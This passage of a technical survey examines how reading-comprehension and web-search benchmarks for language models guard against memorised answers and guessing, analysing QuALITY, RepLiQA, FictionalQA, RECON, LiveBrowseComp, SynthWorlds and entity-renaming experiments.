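By this measure the system wrote better answers than people did, but volunteers who compared the two directly preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. Human judges also had trouble telling whether a fluent paragraph about a subject like electronics was correct, because they took only about two minutes per pair and were often unfamiliar with the subject.

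### QuALITY and the 45-second reader

Pang and colleagues went back to multiple choice, mainly because they didn't trust the scoring of free answers. Their QuALITY dataset has 6,737 questions about 381 passages, which average about 5,000 tokens. Most are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. The length is a compromise, since a person can read a whole passage before writing a question, which is hardly practical with a novel.

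The 22 writers were freelancers, most with a background in literature or teaching. They read each passage in full and wrote ten questions about it. Two groups of crowd workers then tested every question:

- Three or five people read the whole passage with no time limit, answered the question, and said whether it had a single best answer.
- Five others saw the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to search the passage and 5 more to choose.

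If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong and the unhurried ones got it right, the question went into a subset called HARD and its writer earned a bonus. Half of the final questions are in that subset. The whole procedure cost $9.10 per question.

QuALITY's questions differ from NarrativeQA's. About 25% begin with "why", and in a hand-labeled sample 31% were about reasons and 28% about interpretation or symbolism. A typical question is why a character named Syme accepted a mission with a man named Tate. The options are that he needed a way back to Earth, expected a reward, respected Tate, or had no plan for his life. All four motives are believable, so a reader needs the story to know that he expected a reward.

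Even so, models could guess many of the answers. The best system in the original tests was DeBERTaV3-large, trained on RACE and then on QuALITY. It couldn't process a whole passage, so a search program selected 300 words for it.

| Accuracy (%) | All questions | HARD questions |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 43.3 | 38.2 |
| With 300 selected words | 55.4 | 46.1 |
| People, with the full passage | 93.5 | 89.1 |

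Without the passage, the model kept 60% of its above-chance accuracy, more than DeBERTa-large kept on QuAIL or RACE. This is partly because its score with the passage was so low. The time limit does seem to have filtered out some guessable questions, since the no-passage score was about 48% on the easier half. Hurried readers who could answer from common sense would have got such questions right.

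The time limit was less effective at identifying questions that need the whole passage. The unhurried readers judged that 26% of the HARD questions needed at least a third of the text, compared with 22% of the others. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of long-text tests that reused 202 QuALITY questions, found that a few extracted paragraphs were enough to answer most of them. *L-Eval* added questions that do require the full text, such as how many sentences the story has, but those test counting rather than reading.

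Pang and colleagues argue the opposite from an experiment in which the search program used the correct answer to choose the 300 words. Accuracy rose only to 78%, and they conclude that answering requires the full passage. But 78% from such a short excerpt suggests that most questions don't require it. The excerpt may also have hinted at the correct answer, since the program chose it for resembling that answer.

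QuALITY is still in use. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026), for example, uses it to test a method for searching long stories. The 55% score no longer shows how well current models perform, since they can take in the whole passage at once. The 2026 tests by Eltahir and colleagues don't provide a newer no-passage figure, because they left out the questions that models could answer without reading. The stories have been on Project Gutenberg for years, so the share of questions that a current model can answer without the passage may well be higher than 43%.

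### Taking the options away again

Ou and Lapata also used two multiple-choice benchmarks based on novels, NovelQA and the detective-fiction benchmark DetectiveQA. They withheld the options, used the text of the correct option as the reference answer, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the responses. Their best scores with Qwen3-235B were 60% on NovelQA and 40% on DetectiveQA. Scores would presumably be higher if the options were shown, so these results aren't directly comparable with multiple-choice scores.

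This conversion suits a question with a definite answer, such as who committed the murder, but works less well for a question about feelings. One QuALITY question is how Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement, and the right option is that she is sorry she reacted before watching all of it. The four options show the reader which aspect of her feelings matters. A reader who can't see them could fairly answer "embarrassed", and the mark would depend on how generous the judge is.

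To check GPT-4o as a judge, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared its verdicts with their own on 100 answers for their benchmark, *SagaScale*. Agreement was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmark's questions have objective answers, which makes judging easier. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* describes asking its judge about each answer five times and finding that its verdicts rarely changed. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with people, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

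True-or-false claims avoid both problems to some extent, because they are easy to mark and have no distractors to eliminate. Question writers for *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) were instructed to write pairs of claims about a novel, one true and one false. In the sample false claim, Martha marries an art broker despite her romance with Patrick, but in the novel the romance came after the marriage. If a model has to get both claims in a pair right, it would score 25% by guessing.

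### Novels too new to have been read

None of these measures stops a model that already knows the book from answering from memory. SagaScale therefore filtered its questions. Du and colleagues collected 103 novels in English and Chinese, including copyrighted ones, and had a model write questions from each book and its page on Wikipedia or Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. They then asked four leading models of 2025 to answer without the books, and removed every question that any of the four got right. Of 11,584 questions, 1,124 remained after this filter and two others. This filter removed most of the rejected questions, so the four models together probably knew the answers to about half of the questions or more.

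On the remaining questions, no model scored above 11.7% without the book, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% with it. This gap is good evidence that Gemini was using the text. As with RECON, though, the models used to filter the questions were also among those tested, and a newer model that has learned more about these novels could do better from memory.

Using new novels would be simpler, but no question-answering benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to do it. *NovelHopQA* (2025) takes all its texts from Project Gutenberg, and SagaScale accepted only novels with an encyclopedia entry. *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest. It uses five novels published in late 2024 and 2025, to reduce the chance that models had seen them. But the task is to continue the story after the opening chapters in the author's style, so it doesn't test whether a model understood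 the plot.

Copyright is one likely obstacle. SagaScale's public release includes only the novels that are out of copyright, and other researchers can't easily repeat a test without the texts. A new novel can also be partly familiar if it belongs to a series, so the people who wrote the true-or-false pairs had to make sure that nobody could judge their claims about such a book without reading it. And a book stops being new once models train on it or its reviews. A novel from late 2024 offers little protection against a model released in late 2026, which is one reason some researchers now use texts written specially for a test.

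## Texts the model cannot have read: RepLiQA, FictionalQA and LiveBrowseComp

QuAIL's designers relied on little-known fiction and personal stories, but those texts were already on public websites, so a model could have read them if its developers had collected those pages. Later designers tried to avoid this problem by using texts or facts that did not exist when the model's training ended. Some paid people to invent documents, some had a language model invent them, and some asked about events from the previous few weeks.

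These approaches work only on models whose training data predate the text, and they prevent recall but not guessing. The werewolf story in QuAIL was new to every model when it was written, but a model could still guess without reading it that a beast's bite was more likely to be dangerous than helpful.

### RepLiQA's commissioned documents

In *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) describe a dataset they commissioned at ServiceNow, a business software company. Their 2024 blog post, also called *RepLiQA*, gives the example of a question about a company's parental leave policy. No public source contains the policy, so a model has to find the answer in the document.

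A data contractor in India hired 80 to 90 writers, who produced 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each. The documents cover 17 topics, including company policies, cybersecurity news and regional cooking. The writers took names from random name generators and checked online that they didn't match real people or places. Writing, questions and checks together cost 620 rupees (about $7) per document.

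Each RepLiQA document has five questions, 89,770 in total. Workers who hadn't seen the full document wrote the questions from an automatic summary, so about 21% ask about things the document doesn't mention and can't be answered from it. The instructions required each question to identify its subject, as in "Where was John Smith born?" instead of "Where was he born?" This makes the question clear without the document, but it gives a model more to guess from. One document reports a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University, and the question asks which incident showed the role of insiders in security breaches at educational institutions. "A ransomware attack" is a natural guess, and it contains two of the six words in the reference answer.

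The contractor says its writers used no language model, but there are signs that some did. Twenty-five documents end with a note such as "No conclusion provided as requested", although the contractor reported no such request, and about 130 contain unfilled placeholders such as "[Your Company]". The researchers ran AI-detection software but considered the results inconclusive. A machine-written document would still be new, but if a writer used a commercial chatbot, the chatbot's provider may have had a copy before the dataset was released.

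### Scores with and without the document

Monteiro and colleagues tested 18 models on the first of RepLiQA's five parts, using the Wikipedia version of TriviaQA for comparison. Their main score was recall, which, unlike F1, doesn't penalize extra words. They also tested six of the models without the documents.

| Recall (%) | TriviaQA, with text | TriviaQA, no text | RepLiQA, with text | RepLiQA, no text |
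|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 71.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 19.4 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |
| Mistral Small | 84.3 | 80.9 | 64.4 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |

Most of these models scored about the same on TriviaQA with or without the text, and three did slightly better without it. On RepLiQA, scores fell sharply without the text, which is strong evidence that most of the answers were not in the models' weights.

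Most of the recall that models still achieve on RepLiQA without the text does not come from knowledge. GPT-3.5 had the highest recall, 34.7%, but it gave the exact reference answer only 0.02% of the time, and only 8% of its words were in the reference. Its answers were long, which made them more likely to include words from the reference. GPT-4o probably scored lowest because it wrote less or declined more often.

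Some questions can also be guessed even though their setting is invented. One asks what act Simon, who had won an award for the most pogo-stick jumps in a minute, presented at an event. The answer is pogo-stick jumping. Another asks what the fictional Dr. Moreno said about lack of sleep and mental health. The answer, that it raises the risk of depression and anxiety, is ordinary medical advice.

All the models scored higher on TriviaQA than on RepLiQA when they had the text, and the researchers suggest that the models may rely on memory more than on reading. The scores without text show that memory is enough to answer most TriviaQA questions, but the gap between the datasets has other causes. TriviaQA's answers are mostly short names, while some of RepLiQA's are whole sentences, and a model that paraphrases a sentence correctly loses points. GPT-4o matched the reference exactly on 77% of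 the TriviaQA questions and 26% of the RepLiQA ones. The scores with text also seem to include RepLiQA's unanswerable questions, which the scores without text leave out. A cleaner comparison would change only whether the facts are familiar. SynthWorlds, covered in the next section, tries to do this.

The researchers also conclude that larger models aren't necessarily better at finding information in a text, and that GPT-3.5 would probably beat GPT-4 on private documents. These conclusions depend heavily on the choice of score. GPT-4o had the highest F1 score of all the models on RepLiQA, at 61.9, while GPT-3.5 scored 33.3.

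In another test, the researchers gave models only the unanswerable questions, without the documents, and told them to reply "unanswerable" when they didn't know. The models gave that reply less often than when they had the documents, even though it was always correct. Having an irrelevant text apparently helped them recognize that the information was missing.

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tested newer models on the last part of RepLiQA. It used only questions whose answers appear word for word in the document, gave the models 20 paragraphs, and counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 70. GPT-5.2 got 82.8% right, Mistral Small 3.2, a much smaller model, got 85.2%, and Llama 3.2 with only 3 billion parameters got 73.0%. GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be worse at reading comprehension than Mistral Small, so many of the errors probably come from the scoring.

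### What happened once all five parts were public

Monteiro and colleagues knew that publishing the documents would end their protection, so they released them in stages. The first part came out in June 2024, the second in December 2024, and the others in February, April and June 2025. They recommended testing on the latest part, and proposed measuring exposure with a *leakage gap*:

leakage gap = score on the first part − score on the latest part

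The researchers assigned documents to the parts at random within each topic, so a model that has seen none of them should score about the same on every part. If a model scores 68 on the first part and 60 on the latest, it has probably learned something about the first. With nearly 18,000 questions in each part, even a gap of one or two points is unlikely to be due to chance.

All five parts of RepLiQA are now public. Buchmann and Gurevych, who used the last part as their test set, confirm that the releases ran from June 2024 to June 2025. RepLiQA's guarantee holds only for models whose training data end before June 2025, and the cutoff is earlier for the earlier parts. The leakage gap no longer works for newer models, because a model trained on both the first and last parts could score 68 on each, and the gap of zero would look the same as no leakage.

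People have also trained models on RepLiQA, as they did on QuAIL. Monteiro and colleagues asked people not to do this, but the license allows it. Buchmann and Gurevych used the first three parts for training. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) describes training a model to extract answers on one part and testing it on another, and *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes splitting the documents into training and test sets. These uses are sensible because the test documents stay separate, but a model trained this way can still pick up the writers' habits.

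Testing can also expose a dataset before it is published. Monteiro and colleagues had to send the documents over the internet to test commercial models, so they treat the first part of the dataset as possibly leaked from May 2024, a few weeks before its release. Ten documents had gone to online services as early as January. Any secret benchmark has the same problem, because testing a commercial model requires sending the text to its provider.

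### FictionalQA: documents invented by a model

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, needed invented facts for a different reason. They study how models memorize what they train on, so they wanted facts that a model could have learned only from their documents. GPT-4o generated the dataset in four stages:

1. It wrote 100 seeds, each a short premise for a fictional event. The prompts included a year and some unusual words, to make the seeds more varied.
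2. It expanded each seed into a sheet of details, such as people and places.
3. It turned each sheet into 15 documents, written as news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts.
4. It wrote five questions about each document, with a short answer to each.

That makes 1,500 documents and 7,500 questions. The researchers avoided science fiction and fantasy because they wanted the documents to read like ordinary web pages. But an event that resembles real ones is easier to guess.

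To find the guessable questions, the researchers had GPT-4o answer every question twice, first from the question alone and then with the document. If the first answer is right, the question is guessable. If the answer is wrong even with the document, the question or its reference answer is probably faulty. The researchers marked the guessable questions and left them out of their multiple-choice tests.

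The filter is fairly strict because GPT-4o did both the writing and the guessing, and it ought to be good at predicting its own inventions. But the researchers added the multiple-choice options after the blind test, so the filter would miss a question that is impossible to guess from its wording alone but can become easy when three of its four options are implausible.

In an outside test, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026, *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*) asked four small models 1,900 of the questions in free-answer form and had another model judge the answers.

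| Correct answers (%) | No document | One document | Five documents in different styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1.7 | 53.2 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.4 | 69.6 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.1 | 72.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 4.0 | 68.9 | 80.1 |

The low no-document scores don't seem to result from selection, since Ross and colleagues describe no step that removes guessable questions. They did remove 959 of the 7,500 questions, but because GPT-4o couldn't produce the reference answer from the question's own document. Nearly 13% of the original questions therefore had a fault that would lower a good reader's score.

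Because the models couldn't rely on parametric knowledge, the researchers could attribute changes in the scores to the documents. Five copies of the same document were hardly better than one, and five paraphrases weren't much better, but five separately written documents raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points. Accuracy with a single document also depended on its style, averaging 80% across the four models for an encyclopedia entry and 53% for a social media post, although GPT-4o could find the answer in both.

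FictionalQA's own experiments show that a dataset can lose its protection when models train on its documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues continued training existing models on ordinary web text with the fictional documents mixed in at 5%, and the models became better at answering the questions without being given the documents. They improved least when trained on the concise fact sheets and more when trained on the varied documents. If that holds elsewhere, a benchmark whose contents people quote and discuss in many forms is at more risk than one that exists as a single file. The fictional share of the training data was far higher than any benchmark's share of a web crawl, so the experiments don't show how quickly this would happen in practice.

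Some results also suggest that the models learned what this kind of invented text is like, as well as individual facts. A model trained on some of the documents might therefore do better on questions about the others.

The dataset is on Hugging Face, so newer models may have trained on it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also published the code, so anyone can generate a new set of events. This is much cheaper than commissioning new documents, although a new set generated with the same model would probably share some of the old set's patterns.

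### Why a filtered benchmark has a low score without the text

RECON, the benchmark of long case files, also uses texts that no model can have read. A program works out the events, evidence and answers for 24 criminal, medical and financial cases, and a language model only turns them into prose. *RECON* dropped a question if at least two of three models (GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) got it right in a blind test. This removed 190 questions, 11.8% of the total. Because the cases are invented, the models could hardly have recalled these answers. They must have inferred them from the wording or the options, or been lucky.

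Luck alone can make such a filter look effective. Suppose that three models guess at random on 64 questions with four options each, so that each model gets 16 right, or 25%. On average, the results would be:

| Models that guess right | Questions | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Kept |
| One | 27 | Kept |
| Two | 9 | Removed |
| Three | 1 | Removed |

The filter leaves 54 questions, and each model got 9 of them right. Each model's score has fallen from 25% to 16.7%, which is below chance, although the remaining questions are no harder to guess than the ones removed. A fourth model guessing at random would still get 25% of them right on average, and so would the original three if they guessed again.

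Real models don't guess independently, and many of RECON's questions ask for a number, an ordering or a written answer, which are harder to guess. But on any benchmark with this rule, at most one of the three models is right on each remaining question, so their scores add up to at most 100% and average at most 33%. A stricter rule like SagaScale's, which removed every question that any of the models got right, would make all their scores zero.

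Whether the filter also works against other models depends on whether they find the same questions easy. The earlier RACE experiment suggests they may not. Without the passage, crowd workers got 39% of the questions right and RoBERTa got 47%, but both were right on only 18%. If the researchers had removed every question that the crowd workers guessed, RoBERTa would still have been right on 29 of every 61 questions left, about the same rate as before. Two language models trained on similar text probably have more in common than a model and a person do, so a filter should carry over better between them, but how much better needs to be measured.

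RECON's 11.8% figure is more useful because it covers the questions before any selection. The informative test of the filtered set is to run a model that wasn't used for the filtering, without giving it the case files. Correct guesses matter more on RECON than on an easy benchmark because, apart from a control that received the underlying facts in structured form, no system got more than 22.4% right even with the files. A model that could guess 10% would have almost half of the best score.

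### Turning off the search engine

*LiveBrowseComp* applies the same reasoning to agents that search the web. These agents don't receive a passage, so the equivalent of the no-passage test is to turn off their tools. The researchers tested six models this way on four existing benchmarks: BrowseComp, which has questions that require long web searches; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH; GAIA, a test of general assistants; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

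Without tools, the models solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions, with an average of 38.9%. These figures are inflated because a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. If attempts were independent, a model with a 12% chance on each would solve 40% of the questions. They usually aren't, so the rate for a single attempt is probably between 12% and 39%. Humanity's Last Exam also tests knowledge and reasoning, so a model that answers its questions without searching has not taken a shortcut. The result is more troubling for BrowseComp, where one model, MiniMax M2.5, solved 44.5% of the questions without opening a web page.

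In a second experiment, the researchers let the agents search a fixed library of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answer. The average fell from 26.1% with no search to 6.2%. The researchers conclude that agents mostly use search to confirm what they already suspect, and abandon correct guesses when they find no support. This may be right, but the agents had other reasons to change their answers. The library still contained irrelevant documents that looked relevant. Also, models without tools were told to commit to their best guess, while those using the default search prompt were told to check rigorously against several sources, which arguably means dropping unsupported guesses.

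### Questions about the past 90 days

In response, the researchers built a benchmark of 335 questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. They collected recent events from six public databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They then removed well-known events, because models can pick those up quickly through later updates, and any whose answer might still change, such as a film's total earnings.

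Annotators turned the remaining events into questions that take several steps to solve. One starts from an eight-minute film released in March 2026. The question describes the names of its two production companies, its theme of diaspora, and the fact that one person directed it and played the lead, and asks for the title. Other people then checked each question in three ways:

- They followed the evidence to confirm the answer, and looked for other answers that also fit.
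- Three people tried to solve the question with a search engine, and the researchers dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.
- They looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if they found them.

Sometimes the recent fact is needed for only one step of the question. One sample question starts from a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of an older one in an email marketing tool, and the answer is 2020. A model may well know about the older vulnerability, and a year is not hard to guess, but without the recent clue the model can't be sure which vulnerability the question means.

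Without tools, every model scored below 2%, answering at most six questions correctly. The researchers did not remove questions because models could answer them without tools, so selection did not produce these low scores in the way it would for RECON.

With search, 11 models scored 28.0% to 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but its results table shows drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6.

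### How much of the drop comes from harder questions

To check whether the new questions were simply harder, the researchers gave questions from both benchmarks to people who hadn't written any of them. The solvers could give up only after trying for at least two hours. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people, but they may not be equally hard for agents.

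The agents all used a single search service, and the paper acknowledges that results may depend on what that service covers. A search index is likely to miss obscure pages that are only a few weeks old. The agents were also limited to 250 steps, could hold only a fixed amount of text, and could not summarize earlier findings. The new questions took them more searches, so they would have reached these limits more often.

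The models' scores give a rough idea of how much memory can explain. The table shows the six models that the researchers also tested without tools on BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp.

| Model | No tools, BrowseComp-Plus (%) | Search, BrowseComp (%) | Search, LiveBrowseComp (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
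| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |

Five of the six models lost more points on the new questions than they had scored without tools, even though the first column counts the best of four attempts and so overstates what they remember. Losing remembered answers can't explain the whole drop. MiniMax M2.5 remembered about twice as much as the others and lost about as many points. So either the new questions are harder for agents, or partial memories help an agent search even when they aren't enough to answer.

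Some evidence supports the second explanation. On BrowseComp, agents answered many questions after very few searches, as if they were only confirming a guess. These quick answers largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

DeepSeek v3.2, which isn't in the table, had the smallest drop, 13.8 points, from 51.4% to 37.6%. If harder questions lowered every model's score by the same number of points, they can't explain much more than 13.8 points of the average drop, which would leave at least half of it to lost memory. That is a strong assumption, though, and this limit could be too low if DeepSeek v3.2 is unusual.

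The researchers also say that older benchmarks no longer reliably predict how models rank, but the evidence for this is weak. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version. With only 11 models, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

### How soon the questions go stale

The 90-day window is measured from spring 2026, when the researchers built the benchmark. The paper argues that 90 days is comfortably longer than the usual delay before new text reaches a model's training data, but acknowledges that the boundary is approximate because models' training data end at different dates. Training text collected in the second half of 2026 may already contain these facts.

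Questions about obscure subjects may stay hard to answer from memory longer than questions about new ones. Few web pages will ever discuss an eight-minute film with a tiny audience, so a later model may not be able to recall facts about it even if its title was in the training data. The greater risk comes from the benchmark itself, whose questions are on Hugging Face. A model trained on a copy that includes the answers could answer correctly without knowing anything else about the film, and a search agent could find such a copy during the test.

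The questions can also get harder with age, because the answers depend on small websites, and a page that disappears removes part of the evidence. In one example from the paper's instructions for checkers, a dead link leaves a checker unable to confirm a fact. The researchers keep archived snapshots of the benchmark, but an agent searching the live web may find less than it would have in the spring.

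Replacing the questions regularly would solve most of this, but each new question needs a writer and several independent checkers at about $9.60 an hour, and the paper lists this cost as a limitation. Checking whether the existing questions still work for a new model is much cheaper, since it only requires running the model on 335 questions with the tools turned off.

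## Familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same test: SynthWorlds and edited Wikipedia passages

Scores may have dropped on LiveBrowseComp because models had been answering the familiar test from parametric knowledge, or because LiveBrowseComp is harder. Any lower score on an unfamiliar test has the same two possible explanations. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the RepLiQA study for not ruling out either one. Researchers can separate them by giving a model the same test twice, once with facts it could know and once with facts it could not, and changing nothing else.

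### One set of facts, written out twice

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, built such a pair from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver". They worked outward from the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, kept a densely connected set of facts, and produced the documents in three steps:

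1. A language model invented a new name for every person, place and organization. A river gets a name that sounds like a river, and related names stay related. If Vancouver becomes Metronis, then George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, becomes Altheon Metronis. All dates move forward by 39 years.
2. GPT-5-mini wrote a short encyclopedia-style article about each subject from the renamed facts.
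3. The same model marked the names in each article with their Wikidata numbers, then used the marks to swap the real names back in.

Writing the invented version first keeps extra facts out. A model writing about Austria may add a fact about Vienna that wasn't in its list, but it can't do that for an invented country. The two versions therefore have the same sentences, with different names and dates. In the real version, Robert Silverberg is a science fiction writer born in Brooklyn on 15 January 1935. In the invented one, he is Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood on 15 January 1974, and his native language is Velthar.

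The researchers left out most other numbers, because a renamed mountain 8,848 meters tall is still recognizable as Everest. They also showed GPT-5-mini each invented article, told it that the article described something real under changed names, and removed every article whose subject it guessed. This left 6,290 articles. The model calls for the whole dataset, including the questions, cost $372.

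Two of the researchers checked 798 facts on 28 pages against the text and found no contradictions. A third checked 30 pairs of questions and found them all satisfactory. Some errors remain, though. One sample question in the paper, from the real version, is about when somebody began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the model did not swap back.

### The gap, worked through for one model

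Gu and colleagues define the *knowledge advantage gap* as

KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is a model's score on the version with real names and P_S is its score on the version with invented ones. The reasoning is the same in both versions, so the gap should measure what the model gains from recognizing the names.

One of the two SynthWorlds tasks has 1,200 questions that require two to four steps across different articles. To answer one of them, the reader has to find out that Harlan Ellison wrote the *Star Trek* episode *The City on the Edge of Forever*, then look up the year he was nominated for the Hugo Award for Best Short Story, which is 1971. In the invented version, the episode, the writer and the award have other names, and the answer should be 2010. A science fiction expert could answer the real question without any documents, but nobody could answer the invented one without them.

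SynthWorlds tests models on these questions in four settings. Without documents, the model relies only on what it learned in training. With one search, a retrieval program fetches articles once. With repeated search, the model alternates between reasoning and searching. In the reading setting, the model gets ten articles, including all the ones it needs. The table shows F1 scores for GPT-5-mini and the range of gaps across Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models from OpenAI.

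| Setting | Real names | Invented names | Gap | Gap, other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 15.5 to 19.8 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 to 21.5 |
| Repeated search | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 to 14.7 |
| All needed articles supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −10.3 to −4.9 |

The score of 0.2 confirms that the invented questions can't be answered from memory. The bottom row, which matters most for reading comprehension, shows that the gap disappeared when the models had all the articles they needed. Every model then did better with invented names, some slightly and some clearly. So on this test, the apparent large advantage from knowledge did not come from reading.

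Gu and colleagues suggest that parametric knowledge distracts models from the text in the real version. That may be right, but there are more mundane explanations. Leftover mistakes like "Arathon" would hurt only the real version. A model also loses F1 points for using a familiar form of a name. The answer to one sample question is the chemist Henry Enfield Roscoe, and a model that wrote "Henry Roscoe" would get 80 instead of 100. An invented person has only the name used in the articles, so a model has no other familiar form to use.

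### Why searching widens the gap

A single search raised both scores but widened the gap for all four models. Part of the reason is that a model can answer real questions from memory when the search misses something. A rough calculation for GPT-5-mini treats F1 as the share of questions it got right. If it answered 24.4% of the real questions from the retrieved articles, as it did with the invented ones, and recalled the answers to 21.6% of the rest, it would score 24.4 + 0.216 × 75.6, or about 41. It scored 49.8, so this leaves about nine points unexplained.

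Better search results probably account for some of the nine-point gap. The top five results contained 56.1% of the needed articles in the real version and 45.0% in the invented one. The retrieval program uses a language model to index the articles, which apparently works less well with unfamiliar names. In the real version, the model answering the questions can also combine memory with search, for instance by recalling who wrote the episode and finding only the nomination in an article. Repeated search narrowed the gap, largely because it found more of the needed articles in the invented version (52.2%).

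In the other task, an agent has 30 steps to get from one article to another by clicking links, for example from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds. SynthWorlds tested six models on 1,000 such pairs. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links on each page, it succeeded 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. With the full text of each page, it succeeded 52.3% and 30.6% of the time. The text helped much more in the invented version, but a gap of 21.7 points remained. This was the largest full-text gap among the six models, and the smallest was 9.1 points.

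Reading the current page can't close this gap, because the agent has to predict where unopened links lead. An agent looking for the Brussels metropolitan area, for example, clicks on Ghent using background knowledge that the city is in Belgium. In 35% of its steps in the real version, GPT-5-mini's written reasoning included at least one thing that no visited page had named, even when the model had the page text. For navigation, then, the gap measures a useful advantage from background knowledge and isn't evidence of a failure to read.

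### A paired test on real Wikipedia text

SynthWorlds articles are short and rather flat lists of facts, which may be why models read them so well. Tighidet and colleagues instead started from the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. A program then generated ten invented variants of every article by replacing names and numbers. Hand-written rules kept each variant consistent, so if an article gives fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the replacement numbers also have to add up.

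All nine models did worse on the invented variants, by 1.3 to 5.3 points overall, even though they always received the article and never had to search. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which raised its error rate by nearly 80%. Giving GPT-OSS-20B more reasoning effort did not remove its gap, which was 3.1 points at the lowest setting and 4.4 at the highest.

The drop was concentrated in reasoning questions whose answers change along with the names and numbers, where all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. On reasoning questions whose answers stay the same in both versions, only three models did significantly worse, although the articles were just as unfamiliar.

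The researchers checked whether models were skipping the article and repeating the real-world fact. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to invented reasoning questions matched the answer to the real version, so they conclude that simple recall is not the main problem. The check is limited, because once every name in an article is invented, there is little left to prompt the model to recall the real fact. It also doesn't show whether recall helped the models get the real questions right. If it did, the scores on the real questions were too high, and the scores on the invented ones are the better measure of reading.

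Faulty reference answers could also explain some of the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 325 of the 3,000 invented reasoning questions with changing answers, or about 11%, compared with about 3% of the real ones. People spent around 200 hours reviewing the articles, questions and rules, and one audit caught 15 subtly flawed questions. But a program produced the 12,000 invented question-answer pairs, and errors in a few percent of them would lower only the scores on the invented questions. Having people answer both versions would help separate these explanations.

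### Whether invented names are harder to read

Invented names might lower a score just because they are strange. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into units for the model, splits an unfamiliar name into more pieces, and the model has no associations to help it keep track of who is who. If this lowers scores, part of P_R − P_S comes from the odd names and has little to do with knowledge.

An older experiment shows that this can matter a lot. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, took questions whose answer contains a name and changed that name everywhere in the passage, question and answer. They used real names from public lists, or random letters such as "Uqlcs". BERT's exact-match scores were:

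| Names in the test | SQuAD (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 73.4 |
| Other real names | 78.8 | 50.4 |
| Random letters | 76.9 | 25.4 |

Replacing names with random letters lowered BERT's score on SQuAD by about two points more than replacing them with ordinary names did. On TriviaQA, the gap was 25 points. The difference between the datasets is probably the reason. A SQuAD passage states the answer, whereas TriviaQA pairs a question with any text that contains the answer string, whether or not the text supports it. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such pairs learns to pick names it associates with the question. Random letters remove those associations, and the passage may contain no other evidence for the answer.

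The names in SynthWorlds are much less strange than "Uqlcs", since they are pronounceable and fit the kind of thing they name. Some are arguably easier than the real ones. For example, "The Literary Lantern" is more obviously a literary prize than "Locus Award". They aren't all new. One invented reference work is called *The Midnight Library*, the title of a 2020 novel. The best control is the reading setting, where models followed invented names through ten articles and did at least as well as with real ones. This is good evidence that the names alone don't make short texts harder for current models, but strange names may still have caused trouble in the search setting.

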